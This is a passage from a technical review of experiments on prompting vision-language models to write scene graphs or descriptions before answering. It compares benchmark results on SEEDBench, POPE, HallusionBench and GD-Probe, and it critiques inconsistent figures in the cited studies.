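| Caption instead of a graph | 70.7 |
| Graph with object coordinates | 70.5 |
| Direct answer, no graph | 69.9 |
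| The word "description" in place of "scene graph" | 69.8 |
| Graph without the JSON requirement | 68.1 |
| Unrelated graph | 66.5 |
| Image removed from the second call | 46.0 |

These averages cover seven of SEEDBench's nine kinds of image question. Mitra and colleagues left out counting and reading text in images because they did not consider them visual reasoning. Those are also the only two kinds on which LLaVA-1.5-13B did worse with the graph. Its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on counting and from 60.0% to 58.8% on text, so the graph may be a poor choice for someone who mainly wants accurate counts. Over all nine kinds, the gain from the graph is 1.5 points rather than 2.2.

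Two of the averages can't be right as reported. Without the JSON requirement, the model scored at most 0.5 points lower on any kind of question than when it answered directly, and it scored higher on several kinds. An average can't fall by more than the largest drop among its components, so this one should be at least 69.4, not 68.1. In the text, the researchers say that dropping JSON lowered the score by 2.0 points, which would make the average 70.1. The average for unrelated graphs is also too low, since no kind of question fell more than 1.7 points below direct answering. Perhaps both averages include the two kinds of question that the other averages leave out.

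Even so, the test with the unrelated graph is informative because it is close to the swapped-inventory control. The researchers gave the model a graph that had nothing to do with the question and told it to use the graph only as a framework for reasoning. The model did better with the correct graph on six of the seven kinds of question, so at least part of the benefit came from the facts in the graph rather than its format.

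In a recent experiment, by contrast, graphs written by a separate model lowered scores. Pandey and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B answer 2,362 questions about videos of real rooms. It scored 47.3 with the video frames alone, 44.0 with the frames and the right graph, and 43.8 with the frames and a graph of a different scene. The facts in the graph apparently didn't help here, and the extra text itself may have done harm. Counting scores fell most, from 46.5 to 35.3 with the right graph.

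In the original experiment, leaving attributes out of the graph lowered the score by 1.4 points, leaving out relations lowered it by 1.0, and leaving out objects lowered it by 0.7. The drop for objects may be the smallest because the relations still name them.

Model size seems to matter too, since the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B gained little or nothing from its own graphs. The paper's table gives an average of 66.3 without the graph and 66.1 with it, while the text reports a gain of 0.1. The model's separate scores can't be used to check which is right, because they duplicate figures that the supplement lists for InstructBLIP.

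### Question-conditioned or general

Mitra and colleagues chose question-conditioned graphs because a graph of everything in the image might contain a lot of irrelevant detail, but they did not test that kind of graph.

Pandey and colleagues report some contrary evidence. In their study, an agent walked through simulated houses, and the system asked four questions about each walk. The original prompt for the graphs included only the first question, and the graphs captured just 24.1% of the kinds of object in view. A new prompt asked for every visible object except walls and the like, named from a fixed list of 106. In a pilot on 300 frames, this raised the share of objects captured by 16 percentage points. Doubling the width and height of the images added another 12.3 points.

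The comparison is unfair to question-conditioned inventories because three of the four questions had no influence on the list, and the new prompt also changed the vocabulary. But it suggests that an inventory can be question-conditioned if it serves a single question, while one that serves several should be general, or it will cover the later questions poorly. If the inventory must be general, a larger image may help as much as better wording.

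Question-conditioning also has a risk that matters more for hallucination than for general accuracy. Bansal and colleagues warn that the model may invent objects because the question mentions them. Suppose the user asks what color the lamp on the desk is, and there is no lamp. A request for "the objects that matter for the question" practically invites an entry for one. A safer version would be:

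```
List only objects you can see in the image.
If the question mentions something you cannot see, write "not visible" for it.
```

This wording is an untested suggestion. The answer format could similarly let the model say that it can't answer. *VisRAG2.0* (2025) adapts the scene-graph prompt to questions about several images, and its instructions allow the model to reply that the images are insufficient to answer.

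### JSON or prose

A prose inventory of the desk might read: "A white cup, half full, stands on two stacked books, which lie on a closed laptop. An empty blue cup lies on its side next to the laptop." This contains the same facts as the JSON in far fewer tokens. The JSON is worth the extra tokens only if its fixed fields lead the model to include facts it would otherwise leave out, or make the facts easier to use afterward.

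In the ablations, the graph did slightly better overall than a caption. The caption raised the average from 69.9 to 70.7, roughly a third of the graph's gain. The graph's lead was largest on attribute questions, where it scored 71.8 and the caption 69.1. On spatial relations, the caption did slightly better, 55.3 to 54.5, which weakens the argument that models need triplets to keep track of how objects relate.

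Some structure is still better than none, if the JSON result is roughly right. Dropping JSON lowers the simple average over the seven kinds of question by 1.3 points, somewhat less than the 2.0 that the researchers state. More surprisingly, replacing the words "scene graph" with "description" removed the method's whole gain. Mitra and colleagues think the term prompts models to use something they learned about scene graphs in training. They may be right, but since changing two words had as large an effect as the method itself, differences of a point or so between formats should not count for much, and may well not carry over to a current model.

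The model may write JSON incorrectly. According to *SceneGraphVLM* (2026), commercial models produce valid graphs more reliably than open models without special training. A missing bracket hardly matters if the graph only goes back to the model as text, but it does matter if a program has to read the graph first. JSON is the obvious choice if a program will check or correct the entries, while prose or a plain list is easier for a person to read. Visual Description Grounded Decoding also uses prose, writing a description first and then steering the answer toward it.

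### Length and coordinates

Mitra and colleagues found that 256-token graphs worked best, but length made little difference. Going from 128 to 1,024 tokens changed the average score by less than half a point, and the 128-token graphs did better than the 256-token ones on spatial relations. The researchers also chose the best length using the same benchmark on which they reported results. This suggests that a short graph is enough and a long one wastes tokens. The desk graph above takes about 150 to 200 tokens, depending on how the model splits text. A general inventory of a crowded street would need more.

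Some of the models' graphs included coordinates for each object without being told to, so the researchers tried asking for them every time. The average score fell from 72.1 to 70.5. Coordinates did not help even on the questions where they should have been most useful. Accuracy on questions about an object's location was 63.6% with them and 64.3% without, and accuracy on spatial relations stayed at 54.5%. LLaVA-1.5 may have been bad at writing coordinates, and newer models with better training in locating objects could do better. A program that crops or checks each object would need the coordinates anyway, but these results don't support including them in a prompt that only feeds the graph back to the model.

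### One call or two, and whether to keep the image

The same request can also be made in one call. *VisRAG2.0* has a version in which the model writes the graphs and its reasoning between one pair of tags, then the final answer between another. In either arrangement, the model can attend to the graph as it writes the answer.

Mitra and colleagues did not compare one call with two, so the choice has to rest on practical grounds. One call takes less computation because the model processes the image only once. With two calls, a program can inspect the graph and correct or reject it before the model answers, and an experimenter can swap in a different graph as a control. Two calls also make it easy to hide the graph from the user. For everyday use, one call seems fine as long as the prompt asks for the graph before the answer, because a graph written afterward cannot influence the answer.

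The second call should include the image as well as the graph, because even an accurate graph leaves out most of what the image contains. Removing the image cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's average from 72.1 to 46.0, far below the 69.9 it scored without a graph. In the video experiment by Pandey and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B also did worse without the visual input, scoring 28.6 from the graph alone and 47.3 from the frames alone.

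When the model has both the image and the scene graph, the two may conflict. The context sentence in the original prompt mentions both but gives neither priority. *SceneAlign* (2026), which uses scene graphs to generate examples of reasoning, instead tells the model to treat the graph as the visual scene itself. That may suit a graph known to be accurate, but an inventory the model wrote itself can be wrong. A user could add "If the scene graph and the image disagree, follow the image", although it is unclear how well a model can follow that instruction if it has misread the image.

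### Adding a graph of the whole scene

Bansal and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both a general and a question-conditioned inventory. In their dual-layer method, the model writes two graphs:

- A general graph comes from the image alone. It lists objects, attributes and relations, with a confidence score for each.
- A question-conditioned graph takes two steps. The model first makes a list of objects with their attributes and relations, and then filters and refines the list with the question in view.

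The final call includes the image, both graphs and the question, for a total of four calls instead of two. In the desk example, the general graph would include the coat, the chair and the window, while the question-conditioned graph would again include only the cups, the books and the laptop.

They tested accuracy, not hallucination, and used samples of 1,000 questions for MMBench (another multiple-choice test) and SEEDBench.

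| | WHOOPS! | MMBench | SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, no graph | 59.18 | 62.4 | 51.4 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Thought | 60.45 | 63.0 | 55.8 |
| Two-step question graph | 66.08 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| Both graphs | 64.52 | 64.4 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no graph | 57.74 | 47.1 | 42.8 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Thought | 59.10 | 52.1 | 49.1 |
| Two-step question graph | 63.93 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
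| Both graphs | 60.47 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

These results make the general graph hard to justify. Adding it to the question graph helped in two cases, made no difference in two and hurt in two, and the largest change was a loss of 3.5 points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the general graph can draw attention away from what the question needs. The two-step question graph looks more useful, since it beat the original single-step graph in all six comparisons, but some of the gains were only 0.2 or 0.6 points, which could easily be chance on 1,000 questions.

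The larger LLaVA model wrote all the graphs in this experiment, so the table need not contradict the earlier finding that the 7B model gains nothing from an inventory it writes itself. The baselines are also puzzling, since LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 51.4% on SEEDBench without a graph here and 68.2% in the original paper, a difference too large to come from sampling. The lower baseline leaves more errors for a graph to fix.

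A stronger model's graphs don't always help a weaker one. When Mitra and colleagues gave InstructBLIP graphs written by LLaVA-1.5-13B, it averaged 44.8, compared with 60.1 when it used its own. They call this drop of more than 15 points a slight degradation. However, the individual scores behind the 44.8 are identical to those listed for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

Lee and colleagues combined several graphs in another way for scenes shown in two photographs. Three copies of the model each write a graph. One uses both photographs together, one starts with the head-mounted camera's view and adds the observer's, and one does the reverse. Each copy then revises its graph after reading the other two, and the copies vote on the answer. GPT-4o reached 68.58%, almost five points above Compositional Chain-of-Thought, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 66.12%, almost six points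 above. Part of the gain may come from voting, which often helps even without graphs, and the method takes several times as much computation.

### Asking about a relation in stages

None of these experiments measured hallucination. Wu, Wang and Cai (2025), in *ChainMPQ*, did, for relations. Instead of requesting a full graph, their method breaks a yes/no question about a relation into its subject, relation and object, and then asks about each part. If the question is "Is the blue cup on the books?", the five preliminary questions would be:

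1. Where is the blue cup?
2. Where are the books?
3. What is the blue cup on?
4. What is on the books?
5. What is the relation between the blue cup and the books?

The model answers the first two questions independently. From the third question on, it also sees its earlier answers, and it uses all five to answer the original question. The five answers form a very small question-conditioned inventory that covers one triplet in several ways. The third and fourth questions make it harder for the model to simply agree with a relation the user suggested.

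ChainMPQ also changes the model's internal computation, which no prompt can do. It strengthens the parts of the image that match the subject and object. It then records which visual tokens received the most attention during one answer and directs more attention to them in the next.

The main test was MMRel, about 10,000 yes/no questions on whether a spatial relation, an action or a comparison holds between things in an image. Accuracy rose for all four models:

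| Accuracy on MMRel (%) | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | ChainMPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.02 | 61.88 | 65.20 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 57.58 | 59.90 | 65.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.10 | 67.35 | 73.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.44 | 72.10 | 75.21 |

On R-Bench, a second test of relation hallucination, the gains over direct answers ranged from 2.7 to 6.6 points. On MMRel, LLaVA-1.5's precision and F1 imply that it recognized about 80% of the true relations both before and after, while the share of false relations it affirmed fell from roughly 62% to about half, which is still high. Its improvement therefore did not come just from answering "no" more often.

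Some of the labels are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a man stands on a surfboard. ChainMPQ corrects the direct answer from "yes" to "no" because the man is riding the board, but people riding surfboards are usually standing on them.

The most relevant result for people who can only write prompts comes from a version that passed on the text of the earlier answers but not the attention data. It scored 62.12% with LLaVA-1.5 on MMRel, achieving about half of the full method's gain over direct answers. That barely beat the 61.88% from plain step-by-step prompting, and this version apparently still used the strengthened image data. The full method also takes 3.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.9 for a direct answer. A shorter version with only the two location questions and the relation question took 1.5 seconds and still scored 63.78%, but it also used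 the attention data.

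## Direct tests of self-made inventories

Li and Zhang (2026), in *GEASS*, ran the simplest version of the experiment. Four open models answered each question twice, once from the image alone and once from the image plus their own description of it. The researchers prompted for the description with "Describe this image in detail", so it was free prose rather than an inventory with fixed fields. Each model wrote its description without seeing the question, and the researchers reused it for every question about that image.

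Li and Zhang tested InternVL2-8B, InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B further trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The models always output the most likely next token, so random variation between runs can't explain the differences. Results on the two tests, HallusionBench and POPE, were very different.

### Large losses on HallusionBench

| HallusionBench accuracy (%) | All questions | Question pairs | Figures |
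|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, direct answer | 66.71 | 43.50 | 41.84 |
| InternVL3-8B, with its own description | 59.88 | 34.17 | 33.62 |
| Reasoning-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, direct answer | 61.19 | 34.06 | 36.12 |
| Reasoning-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with its own description | 51.31 | 26.48 | 28.83 |

Only these two models were tested on HallusionBench. The last column counts a figure as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. Both models did worse on all three measures with descriptions, and the Qwen model's score was barely above chance for yes/no questions. If they answered all 1,129 questions, the descriptions added about 77 wrong answers for InternVL3 and 112 for Qwen.

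These losses also imply that the descriptions spoiled at least 10% of the answers that InternVL3 had got right, and at least 16% of Qwen's. These minimums assume that the descriptions fixed no wrong answers. For each one they did fix, they must have spoiled one more right answer to produce the same net loss.

It is less clear how much of this is hallucination, since HallusionBench also tests knowledge and reasoning. Its charts are also hard to describe accurately. *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) found that models hallucinated more when describing charts and mathematical figures than when describing ordinary scenes. A general description may also miss the one edited number or line in a HallusionBench image.

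Li and Zhang attribute the loss to what the descriptions leave out. In a separate experiment on photographs, the same kind of description helped with questions about the whole scene but hurt with questions about small objects. Omissions probably explain part of the HallusionBench loss, but a false description of a chart could do as much damage as an incomplete one.

The larger loss for the reasoning-tuned model is weak evidence about reasoning models. Li and Zhang took the answers to both tests from a single output token, so it is unclear whether the model had a chance to reason before answering.

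### Fewer invented objects on POPE, more missed ones

On POPE, the descriptions barely changed accuracy. Li and Zhang tested the four models on three image collections, and the change across the 12 combinations ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.3. They conclude that adding the description is broadly harmful. That conclusion fits the HallusionBench results much better than the POPE results, where two opposite changes offset each other in the average score.

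The paper gives accuracy and recall but no false-yes rates. The rates below are calculated from those figures, using the formula for a test in which half the correct answers are "yes".

| Model and image collection | False-yes rate, direct (%) | False-yes rate, with description (%) | Miss rate, direct (%) | Miss rate, with description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, MSCOCO | 7.5 | 5.0 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
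| InternVL2-8B, A-OKVQA | 8.2 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| InternVL2-8B, GQA | 7.8 | 6.1 | 22.6 | 25.7 |
| InternVL3-8B, MSCOCO | 2.0 | impossible (−1.4) | 17.2 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B, A-OKVQA | 5.0 | 3.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, GQA | 6.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MSCOCO | 6.4 | 5.5 | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, A-OKVQA | 6.8 | 6.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 7.6 | 5.8 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
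| Reasoning-tuned Qwen, MSCOCO | 6.7 | 5.2 | 22.3 | 25.2 |
| Reasoning-tuned Qwen, A-OKVQA | 7.0 | 5.4 | 19.2 | 23.0 |
| Reasoning-tuned Qwen, GQA | 7.6 | 7.0 | 23.2 | 25.4 |

In all 11 usable combinations, the models less often said that absent objects were present, but more often missed objects that were there. The false-yes rate fell by 1.6 points on average, and the miss rate rose by 3.1 points. The total number of false answers rose in ten combinations and stayed the same in one.

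InternVL3's figures for MSCOCO with a description can't all be right. Li and Zhang report an accuracy of 90.7% and a recall of 80.0%, but a model that misses a fifth of the objects present can't score above 90% on a balanced test. The F1 score of 90.2 is also too high, since a recall of 80.0% allows at most 88.9 even with perfect precision. The recall is probably wrong, which makes the miss rate in that row doubtful too.

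Some of the other F1 scores don't quite fit either. For the reasoning-tuned Qwen on GQA with a description, the reported accuracy and recall imply an F1 of 82.2, while the paper gives 84.0. This matters because F1 and recall offer a second way to calculate the false-yes rate on a balanced test:

false-yes rate = recall × (2 / F1 − 1) − 1

This version also shows a fall in all 11 combinations, but the fall is larger, at about two to four points. The direction of the change therefore looks reliable, but its size is uncertain. The descriptions may have caused roughly one or two new misses for each invention they prevented.

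### Better perception or just more "no" answers?

These models already said "no" too often. InternVL2 answered "yes" to about 43% of the MSCOCO questions without a description and 40% with one, although "yes" was correct for half of them. The same shift toward "no" might raise the accuracy of a model that says "yes" too often, such as InstructBLIP, but Li and Zhang did not test such a model.

A measure from signal detection theory helps to separate a change in bias from a change in perception:

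d′ = z(recall) − z(false-yes rate)

Here z(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. d′ rises if the model gets better at telling present objects from absent ones, but stays about the same if the model only becomes more reluctant to say "yes", which lowers both recall and the false-yes rate. The measure assumes that the strength of the model's evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for questions about present and absent objects, which is only an approximation.

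For InternVL2 on MSCOCO, d′ goes from 2.24 to 2.33. Across the 11 combinations, the change ranges from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.08, so by this calculation the descriptions hardly improved the models' ability to identify what was in the images. Using the false-yes rates calculated from F1 instead would give a small improvement in every combination. In either case, most of the effect is a shift toward answering "no", and a user could get much of that effect by telling the model to answer "yes" only when it is sure.

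Li and Zhang also tested CODE, which compares the answer the model would give from the image with the one it would give from its own description, then subtracts the description's influence. CODE's POPE accuracy was within 0.6 points of direct answering in all 12 combinations. If adding the description and subtracting it both leave accuracy nearly unchanged, POPE accuracy is a poor guide to whether a description's contents are useful.

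### Visual Description Grounded Decoding

Ghosh and colleagues had more success with Visual Description Grounded Decoding, which includes the description in the prompt and then uses it again to choose the words of the answer.

One study began with the observation that models can describe an image well and still fail at questions that require reasoning about it. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite such questions so that a model could answer them without seeing the image. The models did better on the rewritten questions than on the originals. This shows that a model can use visual facts given as text, but because GPT-4 supplied those facts, it doesn't show that the model's own text would work as well.

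The description prompt asks for much the same content as an inventory. It states the task, then asks for the foreground and background objects, their number, their relations, and properties such as color and shape. For charts and tables, it asks for all the numbers and written text. The output is still free prose, but it depends on the question, unlike the descriptions in Li and Zhang's experiment. The description then precedes the original question, and the model answers with the image still available.

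The second part changes how the model chooses each token of the answer:

1. The model computes the probabilities for the next token as usual. The method keeps only the tokens that are at least a set fraction as likely as the top one.
2. For each remaining token *w*, the method goes back through the text of the prompt, which includes the description, and finds the position where the model would most have expected *w*.
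3. The method replaces the token's original score with one based on that position, and turns the new scores into probabilities.

Ghosh and colleagues define the new score with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(*w*) = minⱼ KL( one-hot(*w*) ‖ p(· | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) )

The one-hot distribution gives *w* a probability of one and every other token zero. In that case, the divergence is just −log p(*w* | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁). The method uses −D(*w*) as the token's new score, so its new probability is

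p′(*w*) = maxⱼ p(*w* | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) / Σᵥ maxⱼ p(*v* | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where the sum covers the tokens that survived the first step. In other words, a token does well if it would have been a likely next word somewhere in the prompt.

Suppose a user asks about the color of the overturned cup on the desk from the earlier example. The model gives "white" a probability of 0.5 and "blue" 0.4, so both remain candidates. If the description mentions only the blue cup, the highest probability at any point in the description might be 0.9 for "blue" and 0.3 for "white". The new probabilities are 0.75 for "blue" and 0.25 for "white", which corrects the answer to "blue".

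But suppose the description mentions both cups. Each color may then have reached 0.9 somewhere in the description, in which case the method gives each a probability of 0.5. It checks whether a word fits somewhere in the description, but not which object the word belongs to. The description may still help the model match the colors to the cups when it computes the original probabilities, but the second step discards those probabilities for any tokens that survive the first. The method should therefore be better at keeping out things the description never mentions than at keeping the attributes of several objects apart.

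It also changes nothing when the model strongly prefers one token, because the first step removes every alternative. Ghosh and colleagues found that the model usually has such a preference when its words are accurate. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 had about four serious candidate tokens where it hallucinated, compared with one where it was accurate. The method therefore acts mainly where hallucinations tend to occur, but it can't correct a false claim that the model makes with high confidence.

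### Gains on reasoning tasks

GPT-4 rated the factual correctness of the answers from 1 to 5, with instructions to penalize hallucinations. The method improved the scores of all eight models. The table shows one of the older models and the newest one.

| Score for factual correctness (1 to 5) | LLaVA-1.5, direct | LLaVA-1.5, full method | Qwen2-VL, direct | Qwen2-VL, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
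| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 1.65 | 2.19 | 2.97 | 3.59 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 1.35 | 1.62 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills) | 2.52 | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.99 |
| LLaVA-Bench (conversation) | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.37 | 4.78 |
| MMBench (general multiple choice) | 2.89 | 3.12 | 3.93 | 4.31 |
| OVEN (naming the entity shown) | 2.66 | 2.84 | 3.64 | 3.92 |

The paper's largest reported improvement, 33%, is for LLaVA-1.5 on MathVista. The score rose by 0.54 points on a scale that starts at 1, so the percentage makes the gain sound larger than it is. LLaVA-1.5 also improved from 30.3 to 36.9 under MMMU's own scoring, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the GPT-4 judge.

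In these tests, as in HallusionBench, wrong answers can come from misreading the image or from gaps in knowledge and reasoning. So the results are good evidence that the method makes answers more accurate, but only indirect evidence that it reduces false claims about images.

### How much of the gain comes from the prompt

Anyone can copy the prompt, but changing the decoding requires the model's token probabilities throughout the prompt, which users of commercial models generally can't access. The ablation that separates their effects is therefore the paper's most useful result for people who write prompts. Ghosh and colleagues ran it on VaLLu, their collection of 1,500 open-ended questions, mostly from OVEN, MMMU and a chart-reading test.

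| Score for factual correctness on VaLLu (1 to 5) | Direct answer | Description in the prompt only | Full method | Full method without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.16 | 1.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.03 | 2.30 | 2.64 | 1.95 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2.63 | 2.78 | 3.16 | 2.43 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 2.20 | 2.37 | 2.72 | 1.98 |
| InternLM-X | 2.66 | 3.01 | 3.45 | 2.24 |
| CogVLM | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 2.50 |

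The description alone improved every model's score, by 0.18 points on average. Each model's improvement was between a quarter and a half of its gain from the full method. For LLaVA-v1 and CogVLM, the improvement was no larger than the margin the paper reports next to the score, so it may not be real.

A plain prompt might do slightly worse still, because by default the models wrote their descriptions with visual contrastive decoding, which is itself a way to reduce hallucination. With descriptions written using ordinary decoding, the full method's score for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 2.64 to 2.43. The condition with only the description in the prompt apparently still used descriptions written with contrastive decoding, so no column in the table shows exactly what an ordinary user would get.

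The quality of the description clearly affected scores. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, LLaVA-1.5's score with the full method rose to 2.91, and the other five models improved too. With descriptions from a small captioning model, LLaVA-1.5 scored 2.38, lower than with its own descriptions but higher than when it answered directly. A user with access to a stronger model could have it write the description, but would probably do better to ask that model the question.

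When Mitra and colleagues removed the image from the second call, their results agreed with the last column. All six models did worse with the description alone than with the image alone. The full method, which keeps the image, averaged 2.5 seconds per response, compared with 1.3 seconds for a direct answer.

### An independent test on POPE and CHAIR

Another team, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), tested the method on direct measures of hallucination in *Self-Introspective Decoding*. They ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the official code and the original description prompt, and compared it with two methods that don't use a description. OPERA discourages the model from relying too heavily on a few tokens it has already written. Their own method, SID, subtracts the predictions the model makes when given only the least relevant parts of the image.

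| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Direct answer | Visual Description Grounded Decoding | OPERA | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random questions (%) | 88.8 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial questions (%) | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| CHAIR per description (%, lower is better) | 49.6 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| CHAIR per object (%, lower is better) | 14.4 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| MMBench accuracy (%) | 64.4 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

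On POPE, the method made practically no difference. The gain of 0.3 points on adversarial questions may be even smaller, because other tables in the same paper score direct answering at 79.3%. The comparison has no recall figures, so the model may have invented fewer objects but missed more real ones, as in Li and Zhang's results.

Huo and colleagues suggest that the model's own descriptions contain hallucinations, which would hurt performance most on adversarial questions. This is plausible, especially because the description prompt includes the task, which on POPE names an object that may not be in the image. The decoding rule probably also contributes little on this test, because it favors words that would have fitted somewhere in the prompt, and "yes" or "no" would rarely fit in a description of a photograph.

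The method did somewhat better on CHAIR. The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell by 2.9 points, or about 6% of its original level. The task in this test is to describe the image, so the model in effect describes it twice and can refer to its first attempt the second time. The table doesn't give description lengths, and a shorter second description would by itself lower the score. OPERA reduced both CHAIR scores further without an initial description.

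These gains are much smaller than those Ghosh and colleagues report, partly because the two teams scored answers differently. On MMBench, which both teams used, GPT-4's rating for LLaVA-1.5 rose by 8% in Ghosh and colleagues' test, while ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.8 points in Huo and colleagues' test. The tasks may explain the rest of the difference, since naming an object in a photograph requires little of the reasoning that the method was meant to improve. Good results on MMMU or MathVista do not suggest that the method will reduce the number of invented objects.

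### Accurate descriptions and newer models

Experiments with human-written descriptions show how much a correct description could help. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on images of schoolchildren's handwritten and hand-drawn math work. Questions about whether the pupil had made a mistake were the hardest. Four of the models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, judged mistakes more accurately when given descriptions written by teachers, but still less accurately than they answered other kinds of question without descriptions. The study measured accuracy rather than hallucination, and the models did not write these descriptions themselves.

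The models' own descriptions would probably have helped less. When asked about a drawing's contents, such as the number of squares, the models were about 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate if the pupil's work was correct, even when comparing pupils' answers to the same math problem. One of the researchers redrew a sample of the images cleanly to rule out smudges and blur as the cause, and a gap remained for all four models tested.

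The models seem to have filled in what a correct solution would contain. One pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of paint, and the model reported 9, the number in the correct solution. When the four models were wrong about what incorrect work contained, between 29% and 35% of their wrong answers matched what most pupils with correct work had drawn. A model's own description of the drawing could easily contain the same mistake, and a model that relied on it would find nothing wrong with the pupil's work.

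Relations between objects pose a similar problem. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could learn a relation from a few example images. One of their tests, SVRT, uses artificial images of simple shapes. The other, Bongard-HOI, uses real photographs. Its positive examples might all show a person riding a bicycle, while the negative ones show a person and a bicycle in some other relation. A list of objects would be the same for both groups, but the triplet "person, riding, bicycle" would fit only the positive examples.

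GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models all did much worse than people, and no better than chance on problems with more than five objects. These scores measure the learning of relational concepts rather than hallucination, and some of the failures may come from having to compare many images at once. But if a model can't work out how the objects in a crowded image are related, it is likely to produce false triplets when asked for them.

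### What the pattern shows

The direct evidence doesn't show that a self-made description generally reduces hallucination. On POPE, it mostly made models less likely to say "yes". This is useful if inventing an object is much worse than missing one, but the total number of wrong answers did not fall. In free descriptions, the full decoding method removed a small share of the invented objects, and a prompt alone would probably remove fewer. The clearest improvements were on reasoning tasks, whose scores combine hallucination with other errors.

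The sharpest disagreement is between the large losses on HallusionBench and the gains on VaLLu, because both consist largely of difficult questions about charts, figures and unusual images. VaLLu includes 60 questions from HallusionBench. Only the models in the VaLLu test knew the task when they wrote their descriptions. This could explain much of the disagreement, since a description written for a particular question is more likely to contain the information needed to answer it. But the models, the scoring and the kinds of question also differed. Running both description prompts on the same HallusionBench questions would show how much the wording matters.

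The results may also not carry over to structured inventories, because Li and Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, and Huo and colleagues all used free prose. The newest model they tested, InternVL3-8B, dates from 2025. ChainMPQ's set of questions about a single relation is closest to a structured list, but its text-only version barely beat plain step-by-step prompting.

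## Why the same inventory helps one question and spoils another

Li and Zhang explain their mixed results by proposing that a description helps when it includes what the question is about and hurts when it leaves that out. To test this, they built GD-Probe, a set of 425 MSCOCO photographs with two questions each. One question is about the whole scene, such as its main object, layout or a count. The other is about a single object away from the center that fills less than 5% of the picture (2.1% on average). For a photograph of a giraffe at a tree, the scene question is whether a giraffe is feeding from the tree, and the detail question is whether a second giraffe is lying in the lower-left corner.

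Both questions share the same picture and description, so any difference in the results must come from something else. The researchers used templates to turn MSCOCO's annotations into questions and checked by hand that the image alone was enough to answer each one. A wrong answer therefore contradicts the image, so accuracy on GD-Probe measures hallucination more directly than accuracy on HallusionBench does. As before, the models wrote the descriptions in free prose without seeing the questions.

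### Gains on scenes, losses on details

| Accuracy on GD-Probe, average of four models (%) | Direct answer | With the model's own description | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene questions | 65.4 | 70.1 | +4.7 |
| Detail questions | 70.8 | 63.2 | −7.6 |

Describing the image first helped all four models on scene questions and hurt them on detail questions. Surprisingly, when the models answered directly, they did worse on scenes than on small objects, so there were more scene errors for a description to fix.

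The losses include many answers the models had already got right. Li and Zhang's "detail erosion rate" is the break rate for detail questions, meaning the share of right answers that the description makes wrong. They don't report fixes, but we can estimate them from the paper's other figures.

| Detail questions | Right without a description | Of these, broken | Wrong without a description | Of these, fixed (estimate) |
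|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 312 | 16.0% | 113 | 18% |
| InternVL3-8B | 298 | 14.4% | 127 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 305 | 17.7% | 120 | 16% |
| Reasoning-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 289 | 20.9% | 136 | 14% |

For three of the four models, the share of wrong answers that the descriptions corrected was about the same as the share of right answers they spoiled. Accuracy fell mainly because the models had started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Random disturbance would have much the same effect on yes/no questions, since it would flip right and wrong answers at the same rate. The erosion rate alone therefore can't show that the descriptions misled the models.

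### What the controls rule out

The better evidence comes from replacing the description with other text of the same length. Li and Zhang did this with the reasoning-tuned Qwen model, which had the highest erosion rate.

| Text added to the prompt (56 tokens) | Scene questions (%) | Detail questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 68.0 |
| Neutral filler | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| Description of another image | 62.8 | 65.3 |
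| The model's own description, words shuffled | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| The model's own description | 67.4 | 58.4 |

Filler lowered detail accuracy by 1.6 points, and the real description lowered it by 9.6, so the extra length accounts for about a sixth of the loss. Only the real description helped with scenes, even though the shuffled version contained the same object names, which suggests that the model used the meaning of the sentences and not just individual words.

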